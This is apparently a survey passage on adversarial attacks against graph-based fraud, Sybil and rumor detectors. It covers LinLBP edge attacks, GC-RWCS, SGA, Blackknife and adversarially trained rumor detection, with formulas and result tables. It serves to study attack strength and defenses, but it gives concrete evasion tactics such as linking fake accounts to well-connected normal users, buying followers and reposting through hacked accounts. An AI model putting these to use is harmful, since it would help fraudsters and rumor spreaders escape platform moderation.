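The detector is called linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP). It gives each account a score, and a score below zero means "normal". The platform starts with a small set of accounts whose labels it knows. Each account's prior score $q_u$ is $\theta$ if the platform knows it is fraudulent, $-\theta$ if the platform knows it is normal, and 0 otherwise. The final scores $p$ solve

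$$p = q + (A \odot W)\,p$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every linked pair of accounts and a 0 for every other pair. Every entry of $W$ is the same weight $w$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. An account's score is therefore its prior plus $w$ times the sum of its neighbors' scores. LinLBP recomputes the right-hand side until the scores converge.

Take four accounts in a chain, F–T–U–N, where the platform knows that F is fraudulent and N is normal. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.1$, the scores develop like this:

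| Round | F | T | U | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.045 | −0.045 | −0.505 |
| Final | 0.505 | 0.046 | −0.046 | −0.505 |

LinLBP classifies T as fraudulent. If T gains a link to N, its score falls to −0.006 and LinLBP classifies it as normal. Cutting T's link to F also works, lowering the score to −0.005. A link to another unlabeled account with U's score would help less than a tenth as much as the link to N, so the attacker's success depends heavily on which accounts they can identify as good neighbors.

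LinLBP adds up the scores of a node's neighbors, whereas an R-GCN averages them. A normal account with hundreds of normal friends can therefore have a very negative score, which makes it a valuable neighbor for a fake account. LinLBP also has no learned parameters, so evasion and poisoning are nearly the same. Wang and Gong describe their attack as evasion, but Gong's lecture slides, *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-based Methods*, present it as poisoning.

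### What the attacker knows and what each edge costs

Wang and Gong describe the attacker's knowledge along three dimensions: whether the attacker knows the parameters $\theta$ and $w$, whether they know which accounts the platform has labeled, and whether they know the complete graph or only part of it. In every case, the attacker knows the fraudulent accounts and the links between them. Unlike the 2024 definition by Lyu and colleagues, this description separates what the attacker sees from what the attacker can edit.

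The attacker can change any link with a target at one or both ends. The full Facebook graph in the experiments has 8,078 accounts, so with 100 targets there are about 803,000 editable pairs, or 2.5% of all pairs. The attacker can change at most $K$ of each target's links, where $K$ is usually 20.

Many of those 803,000 pairs join a fake account to a stranger, who would have to agree to the link. Wang and Gong represent this difficulty with a cost for each edit, and they try three cost models:

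- **Equal:** every change costs 1.
- **Uniform:** each pair gets a random cost between 1 and 10.
- **Categorical:** a change between two fraudulent accounts costs 1. A change between a fraudulent account and a normal account that the attacker has compromised costs 10, and a change involving any other normal account costs 100. The attacker has compromised 100 normal accounts, chosen at random.

The categorical model is the closest to a real platform, although Wang and Gong say its specific costs may indicate only which edges are harder to change. The attacker tries to keep the total cost low, but the model sets no limit on it. On Facebook, one attack under this model made 1,934 changes at a total cost of 25,349. At least 67 of those changes must have cost 100, so the attacker was still forging links with strangers.

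### Choosing the edges

Let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker flips the link between $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise, and let $C_{uv}$ be the cost. The attacker's ideal problem is

$$\min_B \sum_{u<v} B_{uv} C_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR} = 1, \quad \sum_v B_{uv} \le K$$

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of targets that the detector classifies as normal. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, because it has a yes-or-no variable for every pair of nodes and because the FNR depends on those variables in a complicated way. Wang and Gong simplify it in several steps. They keep only the pairs that include a target, and they let each $B_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1. They also replace the condition FNR = 1 with a penalty on the targets' scores, so that the attacker minimizes

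$$\sum B_{uv} C_{uv} + \lambda \sum_{u \in O} p_u$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes hiding the targets more important than saving on edits.

One difficulty remains, which is that every edit affects every score. The algorithm gets around it by alternating. It updates the scores once on the current graph, holds them fixed while it improves the edits by gradient descent, and then updates the scores again. While the scores are fixed, the gradient for adding a link from target $u$ to account $v$ is simply

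$$C_{uv} + \lambda w p_v$$

A negative gradient means the link is worth its cost. With the usual settings of $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $w = 0.01$, a link that costs 1 is worth adding if $v$'s score is below −0.1, and an existing link with the same cost is worth cutting if the score is above 0.1. For categorical costs, Wang and Gong raise $\lambda$ to 10,000, and a link that costs 100 is then worth adding only if $v$'s score is below −1. The attack stops working well when $\lambda$ falls below a threshold, about 100 on Facebook, because few links are then worth their cost.

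After four gradient steps, the algorithm rounds the values to 0 or 1 and keeps at most $K$ changes per target. It flips a link between two targets only if that change appears in the results for both. The algorithm repeats this procedure until the FNR stabilizes, which took at most 10 rounds in the experiments.

The penalty has the same weakness as cross-entropy in a global attack, because it keeps rewarding the attacker for lowering a score that is already below zero. The weakness does less harm here because each target has its own allowance of $K$ changes, so edits wasted on one target don't reduce the allowance for the others. Accordingly, the FNR stayed stable as Wang and Gong increased the number of targets, while the cost grew in proportion.

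### Results with the complete graph

Three of the four test graphs contain real networks but invented fraudsters. Wang and Gong took a Facebook friendship graph, the Enron email network and a network of trust between reviewers on the site Epinions, and treated everyone in them as normal. They then copied each network, labeled everyone in the copy as fraudulent, and joined the copy to the original with 10,000 random links. Both halves have the same structure, so the detector can't tell them apart by structure alone.

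The fourth graph comes from Twitter and has 21.3 million users and 265 million links, each joining two users who follow each other. Its fraudulent accounts are 145,183 real accounts that Twitter had suspended. Another 2.6 million accounts count as normal because they were still active, and the rest have no label. The platform's training set had 100 fraudulent and 100 normal accounts on the smaller graphs, and 3,000 of each on Twitter.

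The table shows the FNR for 100 targets that form a connected group. The FNR was 0 on all four graphs before the attack. "Delete-add" is a simple baseline that cuts a target's links to fraudulent accounts and uses any remaining changes to add links to randomly chosen normal accounts.

| Graph | Average links | Random edits | Delete-add | Equal cost | Uniform cost | Categorical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
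| Facebook | 44 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Enron | 11 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Epinions | 21 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | 25 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The attack clearly beats both baselines when all changes cost the same. Realistic costs make a large difference only on Facebook, where accounts have the most links and 20 changes are less than half the average number of links per account. On Enron, 20 changes are almost twice the average, far more than the per-node limits Gosch and colleagues considered reasonable.

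Wang and Gong's attack was less effective when they picked targets at random instead of as a connected group. With equal costs, the FNR on Facebook fell from 0.94 to 0.78. They suggest that connected accounts are structurally similar, so edits that hide one tend to hide the others.

The attack also causes more normal users to be classified as fraudulent. On Epinions, the share of normal reviewers whom LinLBP misclassified this way rose from 0 to 10%, which is roughly 7,600 people wrongly flagged to hide about 100 fake reviewers. The rate rose from 1% to 11% on Facebook and from 1% to 3% on Enron. Wang and Gong call the increase slight, but a sudden wave of complaints from normal users would probably lead a platform to investigate.

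### What 20% of the graph means

Not knowing the detector's settings made little difference to the attack. Changing $\theta$ multiplies every score by the same factor, so it changes no labels, and the attack was insensitive to it. The weight $w$ matters more, but on Epinions the FNR was still 0.88 when the attacker guessed 0.5, compared with close to 1 for a guess near the true value of 0.01. An attacker who doesn't know which accounts the platform has labeled can label a substitute sample, using the attacker's own accounts as the fraudulent examples and other accounts as the normal ones. As this sample grew, the FNR rose quickly, then leveled off near the full-knowledge result.

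To build the partial graph, Wang and Gong ran a breadth-first search from a random normal account, collecting its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on, until they had a set percentage of the normal accounts. The attacker planned the edits using these accounts, all the fraudulent accounts and the links among them. LinLBP then classified the targets on the complete graph. On Epinions, the FNR rose as the attacker saw more normal accounts, and at 20% it was already close to the full-knowledge result of 0.99. The other three graphs showed similar patterns.

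The 20% refers only to normal accounts. In the three graphs with invented fraudsters, half of all accounts are fraudulent and the attacker knows every one of them. On Facebook, the attacker therefore knows 4,039 fraudulent accounts and about 808 normal ones, or 60% of the graph. The Twitter result is better evidence, because the known fraudulent accounts make up less than 1% of that graph. But the attacker still knows 20% of the accounts labeled normal, which is more than 500,000 accounts, and all the suspended accounts, which presumably belonged to many different operators.

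*On the bias of BFS* (Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran, 2010) showed that an incomplete breadth-first search finds a larger share of accounts with many links than a random sample would. Accounts found by crawling Facebook this way had 324 friends on average, while the true average was 94. In LinLBP, well-connected normal accounts tend to have the most negative scores, so the sample probably contained many of the best neighbors for a fake account. A real attacker might well crawl the network the same way, so this doesn't make the test unrealistic. But a random 20% of accounts could be less useful to the attacker than the 20% that Wang and Gong tested.

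The gradient formula suggests why a partial view can be enough. Each target needs at most 20 neighbors with sufficiently negative scores, and these don't have to be the best 20 in the whole network. An attacker who knows 20% of the normal accounts on Epinions has about 15,000 candidates to choose from.

This reasoning applies to direct attacks. Zügner and colleagues found a similar pattern in GNNs. Their direct attack still had a significant effect when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, but their indirect "influencer attack" needed the attacker to see 75%. *MGA* (2020) hid random links in a network of political blogs from the attacker and found that its gradient attack weakened only slightly as more links were hidden. Hiding part of the graph therefore seems to be a weak defense against direct attacks in general, although these experiments used different models and different ways of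 hiding the graph.

*RoBCtrl* (2025) argues that gradient-based attacks are useless against bot detectors because the graph and the model are hidden. Wang and Gong's results suggest that this is too strong. In their hardest test, the attacker had a substitute training set and a wrong value of $w$, and knew only 20% of the normal accounts, yet the patterns were still similar. However, their partial-graph tests used equal costs, so a link to a stranger cost no more than a link between two of the attacker's own accounts. An attacker with both a limited view and realistic costs might do considerably worse.

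In a later paper, *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) also attacked LinLBP, using new fake accounts and leaving all existing links alone. They assumed that the attacker knows the graph, so they did not retest the 20% result. They found that popular normal accounts can run out. Each existing account could gain at most 20 new links, so as they added more fake accounts, the later ones had to link to less useful neighbors and the attack often got weaker. On Facebook, the attack hid at most about half of the existing fraudulent accounts it was meant to protect, while on Enron it could hide all of them.

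### Do the same edits fool a GNN?

Wang and Gong also tested other detectors on the graphs they had altered to fool LinLBP. The table shows the FNR on Facebook, with equal costs and a connected group of targets, alongside results for Nettack, which plans its edits using a simplified GCN.

| Detector | No attack | Nettack | Wang and Gong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| LinLBP-style, with learned edge weights | 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
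| Loopy belief propagation | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Random walk | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| LINE | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GCN | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The edits transfer almost perfectly to the other detectors that spread scores along edges. They also work well against LINE, which learns a vector for each account from the links and then trains a simple classifier on those vectors. Because LINE learns its vectors from the altered graph, that result is closer to poisoning than to evasion. The edits work least well against the GCN. Wang and Gong's attack and Nettack each do best against the kind of model they were designed for, but Wang and Gong's attack took 10 seconds and Nettack took 9 hours.

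The evidence about GCNs is limited. Nettack was too slow for the three larger graphs, and the GCN ran out of memory on Epinions and didn't run on Twitter, the only graph with real fraudsters. On Enron, the GCN missed 28% of the targets before the attack and 58% after it, so the edits caused only about half of the misses after the attack.

Wang and Gong speculate that GCNs resist these edits because they make more sophisticated use of the graph. Some of the gap may also come from how the two models weight links. LinLBP gives every link the same weight, while a GCN gives less weight to neighbors with many links, so a popular account that is ideal for attacking LinLBP may have little effect on a GCN. Later results fit this explanation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks*, used a form of label propagation with the same link weights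 as a GCN. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, one node's influence on another is the same in both models up to a constant factor. Their attack does not use the GCN's parameters, but with four changes per target it succeeded 93% of the time against a multi-layer GCN on Cora, compared with 80% for an attack that used a surrogate model. An attack based on label propagation can therefore transfer well to a GCN if it weights links the same way, at least on a citation network.

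An attacker can also query the detector. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker knows only the target's own links but can get the GNN's output scores. Wang and Gong's attacker doesn't need query access, which is an advantage because a platform has little reason to tell users how suspicious they look.

### Detectors that use more than friendships

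In Wang and Gong's experiments, LinLBP catches every target before the attack. Detectors of this type do less well against new accounts on a real platform, because they rely on linked users usually sharing a label, which helps only after an account has made enough links. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) compared several detectors on new accounts in a Facebook network of about a million users. The older detectors, including SybilSCAR, whose published code Wang and Gong used for LinLBP, all did worse than the paper's own method, SybilEdge. A high FNR after an attack is therefore weaker evidence that the attack worked when the targets are new accounts, because the detector may have missed many of them anyway.

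SybilEdge would also make Wang and Gong's attack harder. It uses data on whom a new user sends friend requests to and who accepts them, while LinLBP uses only the resulting links. Wang and Gong's attacker can always create a link given enough resources, but on a real platform some requests fail, and SybilEdge counts those rejections as evidence. Fake accounts also can't improve their scores by befriending people who accept everyone, because SybilEdge gives those acceptances no weight.

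On the global Facebook network, SybilEdge, a detector by Breuer and colleagues, had a 0.91 probability of ranking a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, among new users who had sent more than 15 friend requests. Attackers can still look normal by sending requests to people whom fake accounts rarely contact. SybilEdge can prevent this by ignoring the choice of recipients and using only their responses, but the probability then drops to 0.80.

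## Attackers who see only a target's surroundings: GC-RWCS and Blackknife

Wang and Gong's attacker worked with a sample of 20% of a network's normal accounts but could still add a link from a target to anyone in that sample, including popular accounts. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) considers an attacker who holds a few ordinary accounts. This attacker can tamper with at most $r$ nodes, each with at most $m$ links, because celebrity accounts are hard to hack. The attacker never sees the classifier's parameters or outputs.

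These limits apply only to tampering, because the attacker still needs the complete list of edges to choose the nodes. The attack is also global, and it changes no edges. The attacker adds the same small vector of noise to the features of each chosen node, which is like editing a few profiles in the same way. The method for choosing nodes does carry over to edge attacks.

### Random walks instead of gradients

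An attacker with full access to the model would compute how much the loss rises when each node's features change, then pick the nodes with the largest effect. Ma, Ding and Mei showed that the graph alone gives a usable estimate of these effects. If a walker starts at node $j$ and at each step stays put or moves to a neighbor, with every option equally likely, then $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that the walker is at node $i$ after $L$ steps.

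In a GCN that takes plain averages, the expected effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$'s output is $[M^L]_{ji}$ times a matrix that is the same for every pair of nodes. This requires the assumption that all paths through the network's ReLU functions are active with equal probability. If the labels of all nodes also follow the same distribution, the expected rise in loss from disturbing node $i$ is proportional to

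$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

The learned weights multiply every node's score by the same factor, so the attacker can rank the nodes without them. Ma, Ding and Mei call this strategy RWCS, for random walk column sum. Its score resembles PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages.

Suppose accounts P and Q have the same six friends, who have no other links, and R has three friends linked only to R. With $L = 1$, a walker starting at one of the six friends ends at P with probability 1/3, and a walker starting at P stays there with probability 1/7. P therefore scores 6/3 + 1/7, or about 2.14, and so does Q. R scores 3/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. An attacker choosing two nodes by score picks P and Q.

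### Why a higher loss did not mean more mistakes

That choice raises the loss the most, but it may waste half the budget. If noise at P alone changes the six friends' labels, adding noise at Q has no further effect on those labels.

The same thing happened in the experiments. As Ma, Ding and Mei increased the noise against a GCN on Citeseer, RWCS raised the loss almost in a straight line, while the drop in accuracy soon leveled off. Their corrected version, GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS), raised the loss the least of all the strategies they compared and reduced accuracy the most. It works as follows:

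1. Compute $M^L$ with $L = 4$. In each node's row, replace the 30 largest entries with 1 and all others with 0. The ones mark the nodes that could plausibly flip this node's label.
2. Among the nodes with few enough links, choose the one with the most ones in its column.
3. Rule out its direct neighbors as later choices.
4. Set the rows of all the nodes it reaches to zero, as if they were already mislabeled.
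5. Return to step 2 until $r$ nodes have been chosen.

In the example, P reaches itself and six friends. Once those rows are set to zero, Q's count falls from seven to one, so the attacker chooses R, which reaches four nodes.

The table shows accuracy after the attacker adds noise to 1% of the nodes, which is 27 nodes on Cora. None of these nodes is among the 10% with the most links. JK-Net, a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, had seven layers in these tests, and the GCN had two.

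| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Random nodes | Most links | RWCS | GC-RWCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Cora, JK-Net | 86.2% | 68.8% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 67.5% | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| Citeseer, JK-Net | 72.9% | 60.8% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 46.6% |
| PubMed, GCN | 85.7% | 82.0% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 77.3% |
| PubMed, JK-Net | 85.8% | 75.9% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 62.1% |

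On Cora, RWCS lowered JK-Net's accuracy less than choosing nodes at random did. GC-RWCS lowered it by 33.5 points, but lowered the GCN's by only 7.1, slightly less than picking the eligible nodes with the most connections. Excluding the top 30% of nodes instead of the top 10% weakened the attack, leaving JK-Net with 59.1% accuracy on Cora. Varying $L$ from 3 to 7 typically changed the results by less than 2 points, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many layers the classifier has.

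Ma, Ding and Mei used the classifier's own gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of the features to change and in which direction, so this step was not strictly black-box. They argue that a real attacker would get this information from knowing the subject. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021), the noise came from 20 separately trained GCNs instead, and GC-RWCS still reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 70.0%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the victim's gradients, although training those 20 models does require labels.

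The 2021 paper also shows when the greedy correction is right. Under the same assumption about ReLU, the classifier mislabels node $j$ when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j$$

where $S$ is the set of disturbed nodes. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the classifier's margin on node $j$ divided by how strongly the noise pushes toward the wrong label. The left side depends only on the graph, while the right side depends on the model and is hidden from the attacker.

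In the example, if every threshold is 0.3, P alone flips its six friends (1/3 each) and R flips its three (1/2 each), so P and R together flip nine nodes, while P and Q flip only six. If every threshold is 0.4, P alone flips none, so P and R flip only R's three friends, while P and Q together flip six. Choosing nodes that share friends therefore helps only when the noise is too weak for one of them to flip those friends alone. To account for this, the 2021 paper assumes a probability distribution for the thresholds and chooses the nodes that maximize the expected number of mistakes. Both versions of its attack beat GC-RWCS and the other baselines in 15 of 18 tests.

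### Why two hops can be enough

GC-RWCS uses the whole graph because it targets every node. An attacker with a single target needs far less of the graph, since a two-layer GNN's output for a node depends only on nodes within two steps of it. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used this to reduce the computation needed for certificates, leaving out nodes too far away to affect the target without changing the target's output.

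*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduces SGA, an attack that also uses the fact that a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two steps of it. SGA's surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU step, so its two layers reduce to multiplying the features by $\hat{A}^2$, where $\hat{A}$ holds the link weights. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for two nodes more than two steps apart is zero. SGA extracts the target's two-hop neighborhood and adds a few outside nodes from the class that the surrogate ranks as next most likely for the target. It then repeatedly flips the edge with the most useful gradient. On PubMed this took 0.02 seconds per target, compared with 39.5 seconds for Nettack.

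SGA did almost as well as Nettack despite its smaller view of the graph. In poisoning tests that allowed as many changes as the target had links, SGA reduced a GCN's accuracy on 1,000 Cora targets from 83.5% to 2.1%, and Nettack reduced it to 2.4%. When the attacker could change only the links of the target's neighbors, accuracy fell to 56.2% under SGA and 56.4% under Nettack. In the one-edge evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues, SGA's success rate was about 3 points lower than Nettack's on Cora and 5 points lower on Citeseer. Some of that gap may come from SGA's shortlist of new neighbors rather than its limited view.

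Li and colleagues also tried neighborhoods of one to four hops, and two hops worked best against a GCN. However, changing the number of hops also changed the number of layers in the surrogate, so the results don't isolate the effect of how much the attacker sees.

SGA computes on two hops but draws on more information than that:

- **Labels:** it trains the surrogate on labeled nodes from the whole graph.
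- **Link counts:** the counts behind a GCN's link weights include links that lead out of the neighborhood. Take the earlier weight of 1/20 between nodes with $d = 4$ and $d = 100$, and suppose the second node lies at the edge of the neighborhood. An attacker who sees only one of the outer node's links, and so counts $d = 2$ with the link to itself, would estimate 0.35, seven times too much. SGA avoids this by using link counts from the full graph. An R-GCN divides by the receiving node's count, so there the outermost nodes' counts don't matter.
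- **New neighbors' neighbors:** when the attacker links the target to an outside node, that node's own neighbors come within two steps, and SGA has to add them.

A two-hop neighborhood can also be large. It could contain around 10,000 nodes in the Reddit network that Li and colleagues used, where nodes have about 100 links on average.

### Blackknife: one hop and no queries

*Blackknife*, from June 2026, describes an attack on GNNs for graphs with several types of nodes and edges. The attacker knows each target's true label and sees its direct neighbors, but not those neighbors' other links. The attacker also knows the types and features of the nodes that could become the target's neighbors, but not their links.

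The attacker can't see the classifier's outputs, so it trains a surrogate that follows the R-GCN rule. The surrogate's training graph combines the one-hop neighborhoods of all the targets, with their true labels. In the experiments, the targets were a random 10% of the nodes of the type being classified. The combined graph contains more than any one neighborhood because targets that share a neighbor are connected through that neighbor. Adding layers to the surrogate doesn't widen the attacker's view, since they only pass the same information among the visible nodes.

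Each edit is a swap: the attacker deletes one of the target's links and adds another of the same type. In the rumor graph, this would mean replacing one reposter of a message with another. A message with three user links and ten comments would still have three and ten afterward, but one swap would change a third of the user average in an R-GCN. The search for the best swaps has four steps:

1. Give each possible deletion and addition a value between 0 and 1, and treat the links as fractional, as PR-BCD does.
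2. Use the surrogate's gradient to increase the same raw-score margin that the tanh margin is built on. After each step, adjust the values to stay within the budget and to keep deletions and additions of each type in balance.
3. Penalize new neighbors whose features resemble the target's less than those of the neighbors they replace. Also penalize neighborhoods that look altered to a second classifier, which keeps retraining on the latest edits.
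4. Select the deletions with the highest values and pair each with an addition of the same type.

The swaps keep the target's link counts fixed, but each dropped neighbor loses a link and each new neighbor gains one. A detector that monitors those accounts could still detect the change.

### How often Blackknife succeeds

The experiments use three graphs. The task is to classify papers by research area in ACM (11,252 nodes), movies by genre in IMDB (11,616 nodes), and authors by research area in DBLP (26,198 nodes). The attack is tested on five GNNs designed for such graphs, with a budget of one to three swaps per target. Rival attacks may make two separate edits for every swap. One of them, from *HGAttack* (2024), also uses a surrogate but draws on the full graph.

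The table shows the percentage of correctly labeled targets that each victim mislabeled after three swaps. The second number in each cell is for the best rival attack.

| Victim | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 76.3 / 42.8 | 72.5 / 38.8 | 60.2 / 30.8 |
| HGT | 84.3 / 40.8 | 69.0 / 59.2 | 63.0 / 50.2 |
| SimpleHGN | 82.5 / 43.2 | 67.5 / 53.0 | 59.8 / 42.0 |
| RE-GNN | 74.2 / 30.0 | 66.5 / 61.3 | 53.8 / 33.2 |
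| SeHGNN | 75.5 / 95.2 | 72.8 / 50.0 | 69.5 / 40.3 |

With one swap, Blackknife's success rates ranged from 23.5% to 57.8%. It had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 combinations of graph, victim model and budget. Three of the four exceptions were attacks on SeHGNN using the ACM graph, where HGAttack did much better at every budget.

The competing attacks may have performed below their best. Against SeHGNN on ACM, a reinforcement-learning attack from Dai and colleagues' 2018 paper succeeded 50.2% of the time with a budget of two swaps but only 12.8% with three. A larger budget shouldn't make an attack weaker, so the drop suggests unstable training.

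Random swaps are a better baseline. Against HGT with three swaps, Blackknife beat them by 52.5 percentage points on ACM, 28.0 on DBLP and 24.2 on IMDB. Together with the table, these margins imply that random swaps succeeded roughly 32%, 41% and 39% of the time, which is better than HGAttack's 32.0% on DBLP and 23.8% on IMDB. Much of the damage therefore comes from replacing three of a target's links, regardless of how the swaps are chosen. If a target has only three links of some type, three swaps can replace them all, and its original label may no longer be correct, as Gosch and colleagues warned about PR-BCD.

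The attack also remained fairly effective against defenses. On ACM, filtering out new links between dissimilar nodes reduced the success rate against HGT only from 84.3% to 83.3%. A separate detector for altered neighborhoods reduced it to 64.7%.

None of the experiments varies how much of the graph the attacker can see. HGAttack has access to more of the graph than Blackknife, but it is a different algorithm, so comparing the two can't show how much access to a second hop would help Blackknife. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes attacks with partial knowledge of the graph as largely underexplored, and suggests that attackers could use a language model to guess the missing links.

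The closest evidence comes from a test in which a model classified nodes from their one-hop neighborhoods alone. The model reached 91.8% accuracy on ACM, 79.5% on DBLP and 56.4% on IMDB. One-hop neighborhoods therefore contain a good deal of information about a node's label, at least on ACM and DBLP, and a surrogate can learn which kinds of neighbor go with which label.

### What one hop leaves out

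How much a new neighbor lowers a target's score can depend on that neighbor's other friends. In the earlier example, a toy classifier averages suspicion scores twice, and the rumor starts at 0.8 with neighbors at 0.9 and 0.7. The attacker links the rumor to a user who scores 0.1 and has nine other friends. If those friends also score 0.1, the rumor's final score is about 0.60. If they score 0.9, the first round of averaging raises the new user to 0.82, and the rumor ends at about 0.76, only slightly below its original 0.8. An attacker with Blackknife's view can't tell these two users apart.

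Blackknife's success rates also don't measure side effects. The experiments apply one target's edits, record the result, and undo the edits before the next target. A real attacker with many targets would leave all the edits in place. If several targets gain a link to the same popular candidate, that candidate's vector changes, and the links may no longer have the effect the surrogate predicted. Other nodes near the edits may also change labels, as happened to thousands of normal accounts in Wang and Gong's tests.

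The attacker also can't see the classifier's decision boundary, which corresponds to the threshold $\theta_j$. The surrogate may place a target well past the boundary while the real classifier still labels it correctly, and the attacker can't check this without queries. The attacker doesn't know which targets the classifier already mislabels, either. The success rate excludes those targets, but in practice an attacker would use edits on them and might even cause the classifier to label them correctly.

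The experiments favor the attacker in two other ways. For each target, the list of possible new neighbors contains the 5% of nodes of each type whose features are closest to those of the target's existing neighbors. Making this list requires knowing the features of every node of that type. The surrogate also trains on correct labels for a tenth of all the papers, movies or authors. *Blackknife* acknowledges that the attack is harder to apply when the attacker can observe only a few targets, which is probably the case for someone trying to hide a handful of rumors.

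## Disguising rumors through user links, reposts and comments

*Blackknife* swaps one neighbor for another of the same type, whether or not anyone could make that change. On a social platform, an attacker can change the graph only through user actions, such as following, reposting, replying or deleting. In *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Structured Adversarial Learning*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2020) listed ways to disguise a rumor through such actions, translated each into a change to the graph's edges, and trained a detector against a simulated attacker limited to those changes.

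The graph contains users, posts and comments. It links users to their posts and comments, comments to their replies, and users to the people they follow. The definition omits links between posts and comments, but the graph must have them because one of the disguises deletes such a link.

### The disguises

| Disguise | Relation type | Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreader buys followers or follows ordinary users | user-user | addition | the spreader, or a seller of followers |
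| The spreader reposts a normal post | user-message | addition | the spreader |
| The spreader deletes an opposing comment | message-comment | deletion | the spreader, if the platform lets authors remove replies |
| A hacked or purchased account reposts the rumor | user-message | addition | whoever controls that account |
| Someone posts a fake supportive comment | message-comment | a new node and its link | anyone who can reply |

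Yang and colleagues model only the first four. Their introduction describes supportive comments as an easy and common trick, but their simulated attacker can't create nodes. Their example of a hijacked account is the Associated Press's Twitter account, which someone used in 2013 to post a false report of an explosion at the White House, and the stock market briefly plunged.

The first two disguises are indirect attacks. A new follower or a reposted normal post is two steps away from the rumor, so its influence passes through the spreader's account. Deleting a comment on the rumor or adding a repost of it is a direct attack, because it changes the rumor's own links. In the earlier toy classifier, a direct link to a trusted user lowered the rumor's score more than an indirect one did, so a repost from a hacked account may well lower the score more than a new follower would.

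The same action can change different edges in different graphs. The 2022 graph from Lyu and colleagues doesn't record follows, so buying followers wouldn't change it. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* argues that attackers don't know how a platform constructs its graph, so they can't realistically plan edits to a specific adjacency matrix. Its attack simulates sharing behavior instead.

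### What the simulated attacker may change

Yang and colleagues call a user "bad" if they have posted or forwarded at least one rumor, and "good" otherwise. The attacker may change links between four kinds of pairs:

- a good user and a bad user
- a bad user and a non-rumor
- a good user and a rumor
- a rumor and a comment

These rules are looser than the disguises in some ways, because they allow both additions and deletions and don't distinguish opposing comments from supportive ones. The attacker could therefore delete a supportive comment, or attach a comment from another discussion to the rumor. The rules are stricter in other ways. Links between bad users and rumors are fixed, so a second account that has already spread a rumor can't repost this one.

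The definition of a good user also helps the attacker. A newly created fake account counts as good until it spreads a rumor, so even the cheapest purchased followers qualify.

### A game between attacker and detector

The disguised graph has the adjacency matrix

$$A' = A + C \odot S \odot M$$

Here $A$ is the original matrix, and $C$ has a 1 for each missing link and a −1 for each existing one. $M$ is 1 for the pairs the attacker may change and 0 for all others. $S$ contains the attacker's choices, as numbers between 0 and 1.

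A small neural network computes these choices by scoring how useful each permitted partner is to a node, then scaling the scores to add up to 1. Suppose a rumor's permitted partners are an opposing comment already linked to it and two good users not yet linked to it. If the network assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weight of the comment's link falls from 1 to 0.5, and the two users gain links with weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

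This scaling sets an implicit budget, because the attacker must make exactly one link's worth of changes for each node that has permitted partners, even if making none would work better. The changes also stay fractional, so they never become actions that a real spreader could take.

The detector runs a two-layer GCN on both the original and the disguised graph. It combines each result with a representation of the post's text and makes two predictions. If $L_1$ is the loss on the original graph and $L_2$ the loss on the disguised one, training solves

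$$\min_{\theta_d} \max_{\theta_s} \; L_1(\theta_d) + \beta L_2(\theta_s, \theta_d)$$

where $\theta_s$ are the attacker's parameters, $\theta_d$ are the detector's, and $\beta$ sets how much the disguised graph counts. For each batch of posts, the attacker takes one gradient step to raise the loss, and then the detector takes one to lower it. The attacker sees all of the detector's parameters, but it takes only one step at a time and never searches for the best disguise against a finished detector. A later method by Lyu, Li and colleagues trains on reconstructed attacks instead.

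### Accuracy with and without the game

The table shows accuracy on posts from Weibo and Twitter.

| Detector | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| Text and original graph | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| Trained with edits between any two nodes | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Trained with permitted disguises only | 94.0% | 89.2% |

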